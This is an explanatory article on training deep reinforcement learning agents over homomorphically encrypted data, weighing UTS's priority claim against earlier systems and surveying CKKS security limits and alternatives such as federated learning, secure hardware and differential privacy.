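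The final desirabilities were wrong by 0.01% to 0.43%. The test grids had only four or eight squares, including the goal, and a round took 8 to 2,027 seconds. At the slowest setting, 50 rounds on a four-square grid would take 28 hours. Security was also far below normal, because the ciphertexts had 128 to 1,024 coefficients, while practical systems usually have at least 16,384. The researchers left practical security for later work, and a secure version of the same program would be even slower.

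This method needs a model of the environment. Z-learning estimates the desirabilities from experience instead, one move at a time:

new z(s) = z(s) + α [exp(−cost) × z(s′) − z(s)]

Suh and Tanaka tested three rules in 2021, including Z-learning. In the Z-learning tests, the cloud had to approximate the exponential of an encrypted cost with a polynomial, and the encryption settings had twice as many coefficients and a modulus twice as long as those for SARSA(0). In 2025 they ran encrypted Z-learning on a larger grid of 81 squares, again storing the learned values in a table.

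None of these systems trained a neural network. Suh and Tanaka listed neural networks as a possible extension in 2020, and in June 2025 Suh and colleagues still described learning "beyond tabular RL" as future work. An encrypted DRL system would be an advance in this line of research.

### Neural networks and encrypted states

Other researchers had already tried neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning on Encrypted Data*, Jesu and colleagues (2021) encrypted the states with AES, which does not support calculation on encrypted data, and fed the ciphertexts directly into a DQN as if they were pixels or sensor readings. The rewards stayed in plaintext. The researchers also timed CKKS but dropped it because it was too slow.

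An agent can learn this way if the same ciphertexts repeat. It can learn which action to take for a given string of bytes without knowing what the string means. But good encryption gives similar states completely different ciphertexts, so the network cannot apply what it learned in one state to a similar one and loses its main advantage over a table. The DQN learned in small environments but failed on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The state in that task is a list of positions, speeds and angles, which almost never repeats exactly.

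Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because the calculation acts on the underlying values, not on the bytes of the ciphertext. If two room temperatures are close, a network running under CKKS gives similar outputs for them, as it would on plaintext.

In *Enhancing Privacy and Security of Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Aggarwal, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) used CKKS to run a network that steers a drone from its camera images. They trained the network on plaintext in a flight simulator, using an actor-critic method, then fixed its parameters and gave it encrypted images.

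Training on plaintext solved two problems that would be much harder to solve on ciphertexts. As in Orion, the researchers could record the largest values in plaintext and use them to keep the encrypted values in range for the ReLU polynomial. The original program also used a software library to turn the network's output into an action using a probability distribution. They could not model this distribution under FHE, so they trained a small additional network to imitate the library.

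The encrypted network's outputs were close to those of the plaintext version, with an R-squared score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper describes the framework as designed for real-time video, but the average times it reports for the parts of the network add up to more than a million seconds, so one decision would take almost 12 days if the parts ran one after another. The three layers that process the image took nearly all of that time.

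A bachelor's thesis from BRAC University in Bangladesh comes closer to what UTS announced. Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) built two DRL agents that receive homomorphically encrypted images and return encrypted actions. Like the drone network, one learned on plaintext and used encrypted data only afterwards. The other, according to the abstract, "operates fully on encrypted space". This probably means that it learned from ciphertexts, since the abstract contrasts it with the agent that learned on plaintext. The students compared both with plaintext agents that had identical parameters. The abstract does not specify the scores, the encryption scheme, the size of the network or whether the rewards were encrypted.

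In *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence-based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model via Homomorphic Encryption*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe an RL framework for language models under CKKS. According to the abstract, training can take place "entirely in the encrypted domain". The abstract reports strong security and low communication overhead, but not how well a model learned or how large it was.

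### Testing the two claims

The table shows whether each system's agent used a neural network ("deep"), used FHE ("fully"), and learned from ciphertexts (training), the three points that matter most for UTS's version of the claim.

| System | Neural network | FHE | Learning from ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakuma and colleagues, 2008 | No | No, addition only | Yes, by the data owners |
| Park, Kim and Lim, 2020 | Not specified in the abstract | Yes | Probably |
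| Suh and Tanaka, 2020 | No | FHE scheme in leveled mode | Yes, with decryption after each batch |
| Suh and Tanaka, 2021 | No | Leveled | Yes, with regular decryption |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Homomorphic, type not specified in the abstract | Probably, for one of two agents |
| Jesu and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No, AES | Yes, as raw input |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | FHE scheme | No |
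| Suh and Tanaka, 2025 | No | FHE scheme | Yes |
| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes, with bootstrapping | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | FHE scheme | Yes, according to the abstract |
| UTS, 2026 | Yes | Yes, mode not specified | Yes |

The broad claim in the press is wrong. Sakuma and colleagues cite a 2005 attempt to protect agents' privacy in RL. For deep RL, the thesis and the AES experiments both appeared in 2021, more than four years before the UTS announcement. Jesu and colleagues already described most work on private RL as relying on differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a trained model reveals.

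Several groups had protected DRL in other ways. *Data-Driven DLT3 Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Efficient* (2025) describes a system that trains agents for self-driving vehicles using homomorphic encryption and federated learning, in which participants share model updates instead of their data. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery* describes the same approach for hospitals that train surgical robots, with differential privacy added.

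UTS's own version of the claim is harder to refute because the word "deep" excludes every system that learned a table. This distinction matters because a SARSA update needs only a few multiplications, far fewer than an update to a neural network.

The UTS system trains on encrypted data, which the drone network did not do. UTS explains "FHE-enabled DRL system" as AI that can "learn and make decisions" while the data stays encrypted. If the phrase meant only that a network trained by RL makes decisions on encrypted data, the drone network built by Aggarwal and colleagues would have qualified two years earlier.

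"Fully" is less clear, because it can refer to the encryption scheme or to what the server does with it. Suh and Tanaka put "Fully Homomorphic Encryption" in the title of their 2020 paper, though their cloud did only a few multiplications before the client decrypted the result. If "fully" requires the server to be able to continue indefinitely without the user's help, the only earlier system that clearly qualifies is the 2025 system with bootstrapping, and it used a table. UTS did not specify in its statement whether its system meets this stricter standard.

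Searches for RL and FHE also return work on the reverse problem, which does not compete with the UTS system. For example, *CHEHAB RL* (Sefsaf, Arab and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to make FHE calculations more efficient.

That leaves the thesis and the language-model paper as the two serious challenges to UTS's claim. The thesis predates the UTS announcement by almost five years, and its second agent seems to be a DRL agent that learns on homomorphically encrypted data. UTS could still be right if the students used leveled encryption, or if their agent did not update its network on ciphertexts. UTS could also be the first to get such an agent to learn well, even if it was not the first to build one.

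Undergraduate theses are easy to overlook, and even specialists miss work in this area. In 2025 Suh and colleagues wrote that their own two earlier papers were the only closely related work they had found on encrypted RL, although both the thesis and the framework by Park, Kim and Lim had been available for more than three years.

Whether Wu and colleagues or the UTS team came first depends partly on which dates are compared. Wu and colleagues were the first to publicly describe a system with all three features, in a paper from a symposium held on 24–26 October 2025, about five months before the UTS announcement. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the UTS article in 2025, and peer review usually takes months, so the UTS team probably submitted it before the symposium and may have been first by date of submission.

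## What encryption hides from the server, and what it does not

UTS says the AI learns and makes decisions without ever "seeing" the sensitive data. That is true if the encryption is sound, only the user has the secret key, the server follows the agreed procedure, and no useful information about the data leaks in some other way.

UTS addresses who holds the key, since the user decrypts every decision locally in its workflow. It assumes that the encryption is sound. In its statement, UTS promises "full data confidentiality" but does not discuss what a dishonest server could do, or what an honest one could learn without decrypting anything.

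### Security against chosen-plaintext attack

Cryptographers define what a scheme hides with a game between a user and an attacker. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) gives the version for homomorphic encryption. The attacker receives the public key and the evaluation key and picks two messages. The user secretly chooses one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

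Suppose the heating firm picks the messages "occupied" and "empty". Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P(guesses "occupied" when the message is "occupied") − P(guesses "occupied" when the message is "empty") |

If the firm guesses "occupied" half the time whether the house is occupied or empty, its advantage is 0. If it guesses "occupied" 90% of the time when the house is occupied and 20% of the time when it is empty, its advantage is 0.7, and the encryption is useless. A secure scheme keeps the advantage too close to 0 to matter in practice.

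Because the attacker chooses the messages, the definition covers a firm that already knows everything about a house except whether anyone is home. It also rules out schemes that always encrypt the same reading to the same ciphertext. That kind of repetition allowed Jesu and colleagues' agent to learn from AES ciphertexts. The firm can also compute on the ciphertexts, but OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* explains that this normally gives an attacker no extra power, since anyone with the public keys can do the same calculations.

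### The assumption behind the encryption

CKKS is secure in this sense only if nobody can efficiently solve the noisy equations that hide the plaintext, a problem called Ring Learning With Errors (Ring-LWE). Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and most other FHE schemes depend on similar problems.

In November 2026 Anthropic gave cryptographers reason for some doubt when it published four papers on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind these problems. One of its internal Claude models had found the results. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE. Structured lattices have regular algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient, and the new algorithm exploits them. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical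 attacks essentially ignore these patterns.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, found no practical threat to the US post-quantum standards, which also use structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards' smallest versions. CIRG also mentions a separate line of attack for ordinary computers. The computation it requires grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

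The quantum result could matter more for homomorphic encryption, which neither CIRG nor Ryan discusses. The algorithm's advantage grows with the degree of the lattice, which is 256 in the two main standards. In CKKS the degree is N, usually at least 16,384, and designers raise it when they need more security. If the number of steps in an attack grows exponentially with N, doubling N doubles the exponent. If it grows like N to the power log₂N, doubling N from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ raises it only from 2²²⁵ to 2²⁵⁶. The algorithm's full step count includes other factors, so these figures illustrate the growth and don't estimate how hard CKKS is to break.

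Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that as of 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

A server can keep the ciphertexts, so if someone breaks the scheme in 2040, the firm could decrypt readings it received in 2026. By then few people would care when a family had been out, but genetic data would still be sensitive.

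### Who can decrypt

In *Towards realistic privacy-preserving deep learning over encrypted medical data* (Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana, 2023), the client generates both keys and never releases the private one. This arrangement suits the UTS workflow.

In other designs, a trusted third party encrypts the client's data, keeps the secret key and decrypts the results (Shin, Choi and Choi, 2021, *Is Homomorphic Encryption-Based Deep Learning Secure Enough?*). The client no longer has to trust the server, but has to trust the key holder with both the data and the results.

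The same problem arises when several users share a key. A landlord who trains one agent for 48 houses under a single key could decrypt each tenant's readings. Splitting the key, as the factories did in Sakuma and colleagues' system, would stop the landlord from reading the data without the other key holders. But in the version that Narasimhan (2026) describes in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, every party must contribute to each decryption, so one household with a broken internet connection would leave all 48 heat pumps without new instructions.

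### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. A malicious server may also skip steps, alter ciphertexts or invent results. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* specify that the library's schemes are for use with honest-but-curious parties.

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone turn a ciphertext into a new one whose plaintext is related to the old one in a known way. This property makes it useful but also limits its protection against malicious servers. If a server could get the user to decrypt altered ciphertexts and reveal the results, it could work out the original data. Li and Micciancio note that, as a result, no homomorphic scheme can meet the strictest standard, security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack.

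UTS's workflow gives some protection because the user does not send decrypted results back to the server, but the user's actions can still reveal those results. A malicious firm could return "high" when the house is occupied and "off" when it is empty, then listen for the heat pump from the street. It would learn when the family was out without breaking the encryption.

A firm with a contract and a reputation to protect may be unlikely to do this. But in *Useable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Viand questions whether the honest-but-curious assumption is enough for real deployments, and writes that researchers have paid the issue little attention compared with speed.

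### When others see a decrypted CKKS result

An honest-but-curious party that sees decrypted CKKS results may be able to use them to recover the secret key. Under an exact scheme, decrypting the sum of 2 and 3 gives 5, so someone who already knows the inputs and the calculation learns nothing from the answer. CKKS might return 5.0000012, and the extra digits come from noise related to the secret key.

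Li and Micciancio tested this on the main open-source libraries and recovered keys within seconds. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS meets the definition of chosen-plaintext security, but that definition assumes the attacker never sees a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker may see the decrypted results of calculations on messages it already knows.

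One of their examples is a service for medical research. Hospitals encrypt their records under a common key, a cloud service calculates a statistic, and an investigator receives the decrypted answer. Even if the statistic reveals nothing about any one patient, the noise in the decrypted answer could be enough to recover the key and expose the whole database.

The published remedy is to add fresh random noise to each result before sharing it, which hides the revealing digits. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* that this works, and that CKKS would be open to attack with much less noise. The method needs about 75 bits of noise for 128-bit security, or about 45 under a more relaxed definition that they consider adequate. With a scaling factor of 2⁴⁰, even 45 bits of noise would be larger than an encoded 1, so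 the designer would need a larger scaling factor and therefore a larger modulus.

The noise also has to increase with the number of shared results. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, used proof-checking software to confirm how fast. Compared with ordinary chosen-plaintext security, sharing results raises the limit on an attacker's chance of success by:

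√(qn) / (2γ)

Here q is the number of shared results, n is the number of coordinates in each plaintext, and γ is the width of the added noise relative to the scheme's own error. A controller that shared a result every 15 minutes for a year would share 35,040 results. To keep the same limit as for one result, γ would have to be about 187 (√35,040) times as large, which would lose between seven and eight bits of precision. A cruder analysis, in which the limit grows in proportion to q, would require 35,040 times the width and lose about 15 bits. Lee and colleagues verified the general argument but did not verify a particular CKKS program.

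Ogilvie (2025) further reduced the loss of precision in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*. In one version of the method, the amount of noise does not depend on the number of results. In many practical settings, the extra loss can be as little as two bits of precision.

OpenFHE's default protection is weaker and has no security proof. It holds for at least 128 shared results from the same or related ciphertexts, and in practice for at least 10,000. A heating controller that shared every decision would pass the first limit in 32 hours and the second in about 104 days. OpenFHE also has a provably secure mode, which first measures the noise in the planned calculation.

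That measurement is valid only for the calculation the user planned. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) describe attacks on OpenFHE that worked because the noise estimate came from one calculation and the server ran a different one. They consider this a misuse of the library and propose guidelines that tie the security settings to a specific application. Narasimhan notes that OpenFHE 1.5.1 does not include their framework for checking that the two calculations match.

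This weakness is a smaller concern in the UTS workflow because the user keeps the decrypted numbers. Someone who knows only that the heat pump is on "low" does not see the digits behind that choice. The risk would return if the family sent decrypted scores to the firm for troubleshooting, or gave it the decrypted network after training. The firm would then have both the ciphertexts and the results, so the family should add noise to the results before sharing them.

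Using an exact scheme instead of CKKS would not automatically avoid the problem. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) states that "until very recently" cryptographers believed exact schemes were immune.

### What the server can observe without decrypting

An honest-but-curious server still sees when messages arrive and how many there are. If the family's controller sends readings every 15 minutes, day and night, their timing reveals almost nothing. If it saves electricity by sending them only when someone is home, the firm can tell without decrypting anything when the house is occupied.

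Message size reveals less, because a CKKS ciphertext with five numbers is as large as one with 16,384 under the same settings. Missing readings need more care, because CKKS cannot encode a blank. Narasimhan's software leaves its reports of missing results unencrypted, so the server learns where they occurred. The family's controller could avoid this by encrypting a substitute, such as the last valid temperature.

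The firm can also see how long training lasts. If one household stops after three weeks and another after three months, the firm might infer that the second house was harder to heat efficiently, or that its owners' preferences were harder to satisfy. A household could hide when it finished by continuing to send encrypted dummy readings, which the firm could not distinguish from real ones, but the household would have to pay for the extra computation.

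In many encrypted databases, the server can also see which records a user looks up, and when. *Protecting cloud data the moment encryption stops* (Cerf, 2026) describes work at the University of California, Santa Cruz on oblivious computation, which hides these access patterns. The messaging app Signal has used the technique since 2021 to protect users' contact lists. It is less necessary when a server trains a network under homomorphic encryption, because the server's next step cannot depend on a value it cannot read. The server performs the same additions and multiplications whether the house is empty or full. It could still see an access pattern if the user told it which stored readings to use in each update.

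Encryption does not hide an action once the user applies it. Neighbours can hear a heat pump, and the electricity supplier can see a rise in consumption. An encrypted driving agent would have the same problem, since anyone on the street can see a car brake. Cabrero-Holgueras and Pastrana distinguish input privacy, which homomorphic encryption provides, from output privacy, which it does not. The family could make its actions less revealing by sometimes heating an empty house, but it would pay for the wasted electricity.

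### Whether the server did the work

The family cannot tell from a ciphertext whether the firm calculated it correctly. The firm could update the network only once every ten rounds to save money, or return an encrypted random action, and the family would decrypt "low" either way. Narasimhan gives the same warning about statistical studies run by several hospitals, where one site can submit a valid ciphertext of a false result without triggering an error.

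The family could tell from its electricity bills and room temperatures if the agent was useless, but not why. A bad month could be due to a careless firm, cold weather or an agent that was still learning.

Spot checks would provide better evidence. If the firm returned the encrypted parameters from before and after an update, the family could decrypt them, repeat the update on plaintext and compare the results, allowing for small CKKS errors. If the firm did not know which updates the family would check, it would do best to calculate them all properly. Repeating an update for a small network would take a fraction of a second on a home computer, but a family that can repeat the training so easily has little reason to hire the firm.

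In verifiable computation, the server instead attaches a mathematical proof that it followed the procedure, and the user checks the proof without repeating the work. A reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme* describes attempts to combine this with CKKS as preliminary. Narasimhan cites Helen, a 2019 system that protects joint training against malicious participants, as evidence that such protection is achievable. Helen uses secure multi-party computation instead of a single server, and its proofs require extra computation. UTS does not mention any check on the server's work in its statement.

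### What a trained policy reveals

A trained network contains information about the data it was trained on. The server cannot read that information while the network's parameters remain encrypted. The protection ends if the user publishes the decrypted network, sells it or gives it to the firm.

If the family published its heating policy, a stranger could run it on invented readings and find that it keeps the rooms at 24 °C whenever someone is home, even when electricity is expensive. The stranger might guess that the family is wealthy or that someone there is ill. And if the policy chooses "high" on cold evenings with expensive electricity only when the house is occupied, anyone who knows the policy and hears the heat pump running at full power on such an evening can tell that someone is in.

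*Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, reports that attackers can infer private training data and details of the environment by interacting with DRL models. They may not need the model's parameters, so even a policy that the user offers as an online service can leak information.

Shin and colleagues tested a similar risk on image classifiers that ran under homomorphic encryption. They sent queries to the classifiers and used the answers to reconstruct images typical of each category. On average, the reconstructed images passed as the intended category 88.8% of the time. The images showed handwritten digits and clothing, so a reconstruction revealed little about any person. The same method would be more worrying for a face-recognition system, where each category is an individual. The experiment did not involve RL and does not show how much a heating policy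 would reveal.

The user can avoid most of this risk by keeping the network encrypted or private. A user who wants to release the network can use differential privacy during training. UTS does not address this risk in its statement.

The firm may also have secrets to protect, such as a network already trained for other customers that it might use as the starting point for the family's agent. Narasimhan describes a laboratory that uses a secret formula to score a hospital's encrypted patient data. The formula has five unknown numbers, and the hospital can work out all of them from the decrypted answers to five well-chosen queries. A neural network is harder to copy because it has many more parameters, but encrypting the user's data does not prevent copying. The firm could limit the number of queries or add noise to its answers, though either would make the service somewhat less useful to the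 user.

### Data the provider cannot check

A provider that works with plaintext can notice when a customer's data is wrong. If a faulty sensor reported an indoor temperature of 200 °C, the provider's software could reject the reading before it affected the agent. If the data were encrypted, the provider could not see the reading and would use it anyway, and a value that far out of range could ruin the network's parameters.

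The user therefore has to check the data before encrypting it, and many of these checks are easy on plaintext. The family's controller could reject impossible temperatures, limit the remaining values to the agreed range and compare the indoor sensors with one another. Mistakes in the reward are harder to catch. If the installer forgot the minus sign in front of the electricity cost, the agent would learn to waste electricity, and the firm would be unable to tell.

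Deliberate tampering can be harder to detect than a faulty sensor. In another test, Shin and colleagues assumed that an attacker could intercept images on the way from the client to the trusted party that encrypts them. Small changes designed to mislead the classifier reduced its average accuracy from 92.7% to 4.3%. The encryption worked correctly, but it protected the altered images as it would have protected the originals.

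UTS's workflow removes that link because the user encrypts the data. An attacker would have to interfere with the sensors or the controller, or impersonate the user, which is possible because anyone with the public key can create valid ciphertexts. The user can prevent impersonation by attaching a digital signature to each message, which lets the firm check who sent the ciphertext without decrypting it.

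The firm cannot tune the training settings on the family's data, but it can choose some of them in advance using artificial data. Narasimhan describes a test in which the artificial patients were based only on the number and size of the hospitals, the types of measurement, and effect sizes fixed beforehand. A heating firm could do the same with simulated houses, but if the real house behaved differently, the family would have to notice and tell the firm.

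## Other ways to protect training data

Homomorphic encryption is one of several ways to train a model on private data. Federated learning, secure multi-party computation, secure hardware and differential privacy are more widely used. They hide different things from different people.

Suppose a hospital wants an outside firm to train a policy that suggests drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital has the records of 10,000 past patients. Each record lists the patient's vital signs, test results and drug doses for every four hours of treatment, and whether the patient survived. Unlike the heating agent, this agent learns from past records, so the hospital can send all the data at once and does not have to decrypt and apply a decision at every step.

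With FHE, the hospital would encrypt the records, the firm would train on the ciphertexts, and the hospital would decrypt the finished policy. The firm could not read the records or the policy. The hospital would need only sound encryption and a well-guarded key to keep them confidential, but training would be very slow.

### Federated learning

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes federated learning as a way for several data owners to train a shared model without moving their raw data. The firm sends each hospital a copy of the network. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns the changed parameters. The firm then averages them and sends the hospitals the result for another round.

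The average usually gives more weight to hospitals with more data. If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns a value of 1.10 for a parameter and one with 1,000 patients returns 1.30, the new value is 1.15.

Federated learning hides the raw records from the firm, but the firm still sees the updates, which can reveal what the records contain. Suppose a simple network estimates a patient's prospects as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is a blood test result of 4.0 and x₂ is a heart rate of 1.1 (in hundreds of beats per minute). If the estimate is 0.5 too low and the loss is half the squared error, the slopes of the loss for w₁, w₂ and b are −2, −0.55 and −0.5. The firm can divide the first two by the third to get 4.0 and 1.1, the patient's exact readings. Readings are harder to recover from an update that averages many patients, but the hospital has to trust that this is hard enough. The *Reference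 table* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that federated learning requires other techniques to make people's information private. It also lists the bandwidth needed for frequent communication as a drawback.

The method suits a group of hospitals better than one hospital alone. A single hospital would have to do all the training on its own computers, which is the work it wanted the firm to do.

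### Secure multi-party computation

In Sakuma and colleagues' work, companies used secure multi-party computation to calculate joint results without revealing their records to each other. A hospital can also have a group of outside servers do the whole calculation, as in Attrapadung and colleagues' private version of the Adam optimizer.

Suppose three servers use arithmetic that wraps round at 100, and the hospital wants to add test results of 4 and 3. It splits each result into random shares that add up to it:

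| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 57 | 81 | 66 | 4 |
| Second result | 20 | 95 | 88 | 3 |
| Sum | 77 | 76 | 54 | 7 |

Each server adds its own two shares, and only someone with all three sums can find the answer. A single share is a random number that reveals nothing. Multiplication is harder because the product of two values includes products of shares on different servers, so the servers must exchange messages for every multiplication.

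The records and the policy stay hidden from the servers as long as the servers do not pool their shares. The firm therefore cannot run all three itself. It might need a university and a rival cloud company to run the other two, and the hospital has to trust that the operators will not collude. But training can be far faster than under FHE. Private Adam took less than six times as long as ordinary training.

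### Secure hardware

The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as "a secure area within a processor", isolated from the rest of the machine. The processor keeps the data in this area encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for calculations. The firm's staff, who control the rest of the server, should therefore see only ciphertext.

Before sending anything, the hospital needs to know that the right program is running. In a step called remote attestation, the processor produces a signed report containing a fingerprint of the software in the secure area. The hospital compares this fingerprint with that of a training program it has already inspected. If they match, it sends the records, encrypted so that only that program can decrypt them. The program trains the policy and encrypts it for the hospital.

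Because the program works on plaintext, it can use ordinary Adam, ReLU and comparisons, without the approximations that CKKS needs. The slowdown is usually small. However, the hospital has to trust the processor, its manufacturer and all the software inside the secure area. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a flaw in any of these could compromise the whole system. The ICO also lists side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from signs such as how long an operation takes. For example, if the program spent longer on patients who had more tests, the firm could time it to find out which patients those were.

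Physical access is a further weakness. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in *DDRop* (September 2026) that a small, low-cost device attached to a server's memory can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD platforms. On Intel's TDX technology, an attacker can also use it to forge the evidence that a machine is trustworthy, so the hospital would see a valid report from a machine that someone had tampered with. In 2025, KU Leuven announced an attack on Intel and AMD protections that also used a custom-built hardware module.

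An attacker needs physical access to the server to install such a device. Most criminals on the internet don't have that access, but the firm or its cloud provider could, and the hospital wants to hide the records from both.

### Differential privacy

The methods described so far protect the records during training. Once the hospital publishes the policy, someone might still work out from it that a particular patient's record was in the training data. This attack is called membership inference. Differential privacy limits it by adding random noise to the training, so that no single record has much effect on the policy.

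Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, give the standard definition. A training program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

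Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain politician's record is in the hospital's data, then examines the published policy. If δ is small enough to ignore, an ε of 1 means that the policy can raise the journalist's confidence to 73% at most. With an ε of 8, the limit is 99.97%. Real attacks usually achieve less than these limits, but an ε of 8 does not guarantee much by itself. NIST, the US standards institute, called differential privacy relatively mature in 2025 but said that a lack of standards could make it hard to use effectively. Its new guidelines are meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that re-identification will be impossible.

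A trainer can meet the definition by changing how it calculates each update. First it clips the gradient from each training example to a maximum length. With a maximum of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one example can then change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the trainer adds enough random noise to the sum to hide a change of that size. If the noise is typically about 2 and the batch has 100 examples, the average gradient is off by about 0.02. A larger batch makes this error smaller, so differential privacy reduces accuracy less when there is plenty of data.

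Every update uses some of the budget. Simply adding the ε values of ten updates, each with an ε of 0.1, gives a total of 1. Wang and colleagues used a more precise accounting method that gives a lower total.

In this form of differential privacy, the trainer sees all the records in plaintext. If the hospital used only this method, it would protect its patients from readers of the policy but not from the firm.

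### A private policy for treating sepsis

Wang and colleagues tested differential privacy on almost the same problem as the hospital's. They used MIMIC-III, a large public database of intensive-care patients, and divided each patient's history into four-hour windows, from 24 hours before sepsis began to 48 hours after. The state was 47 numbers describing the patient. The agent chose one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, so it had 25 possible actions. It received a reward of 15 if the patient survived, −15 if the patient died and 0 at every earlier step.

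The researchers trained an improved version of DQN with and without clipping and noise. For their main comparison, they set ε to 8 and δ to one in a million, then estimated mortality in three groups of patients. With differential privacy, estimated mortality rose by 0.6% for the least ill patients and 4.6% for the moderately ill, but fell by 4% for the most severely ill.

The fall could easily be chance and is probably not a benefit of privacy. Wang and colleagues report that there were too few severe cases for the model to learn a stable strategy. For these patients the private agent chose larger vasopressor doses, closer to what doctors had given, and the researchers suggest that the noise had made it explore more.

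The 4.6% rise matters more, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they mean percent or percentage points. If 200 of 1,000 moderately ill patients would have died under the ordinary policy, the private one would add about 9 deaths if they mean percent and 46 if they mean percentage points. Either increase is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the private model works "without significant efficiency and accuracy drop". All these deaths are estimates from past records, since no doctor used the policy to treat anyone.

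With stronger privacy (a lower ε), the agent took longer to reach a target survival rate, and estimated mortality rose more and more steeply as ε fell. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A little noise rarely changes which action that is, but noise above a certain level often does.

The guarantee may also protect patients less than it appears to. It applies to datasets that differ by one record, and the algorithm clips the gradient of each training example. In a DQN, an example is normally one step, not one patient. A patient with 72 hours of data contributes 18 steps. The general rule for groups of records multiplies ε by the size of the group, so an ε of 8 for one step would become 144 for the whole patient, which is far too high to give meaningful protection.

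### Combining the methods

Encryption and differential privacy solve different parts of the hospital's problem, so the hospital could use both. Wang and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation can stop an attacker from reconstructing data during training but do not stop membership inference. Zhou and colleagues have already trained single-layer models with both FHE and differential privacy.

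Other researchers combine encryption with federated learning. Zorz describes a simulation with heart recordings in which encrypting the updates kept the party that combined them from reading any one simulated hospital's contribution. Diagnostic accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99.9%.

*Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a system for farms that uses three methods instead of FHE. Federated learning keeps raw data on the farm, secure hardware hides each farm's update while a server combines the updates, and differential privacy protects against membership inference.

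Google uses the same three methods on a much larger scale to train language models for its Android keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A phone first checks a public log to see which programs may process its data, then encrypts the data and uploads it. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. The approved program trains the model with added noise, and Google's staff receive only the result. Outsiders can inspect the program to check that it adds the noise.

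Here the training data leaves the phone, though encrypted, so the method does not fit the usual description of federated learning. Google researchers proposed a broader definition in 2024, based on whether data owners keep control over who may use their data and how.

Uploading the data improved both coverage and privacy. Google's older system trained on phones, many of which were unavailable or interrupted. For a Japanese model, it used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

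Because the server has all the data before training starts, it can also spread out each device's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no device took part more than three times, compared with eight under the old system. With fewer contributions per device, the system needs less noise for the same protection. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with the old one, although the new model's privacy budget was a third of the size. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

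Google measures the budget on a different scale from Wang and colleagues. A standard conversion, with δ again at one in a million, gives an ε of about 3.7 for the new model and 6.6 for the old one. These figures cover everything a device contributed, so the protection is considerably stronger than in the sepsis study.

The system still depends on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two of the hardware technologies that *DDRop* examined, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known limitations. They have so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, which is small for a language model but about 7,600 times the size of the network that the UTS team trained on encrypted data in 2024.

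### When FHE is the better choice

The table compares the methods for the hospital, assuming it uses each one alone.

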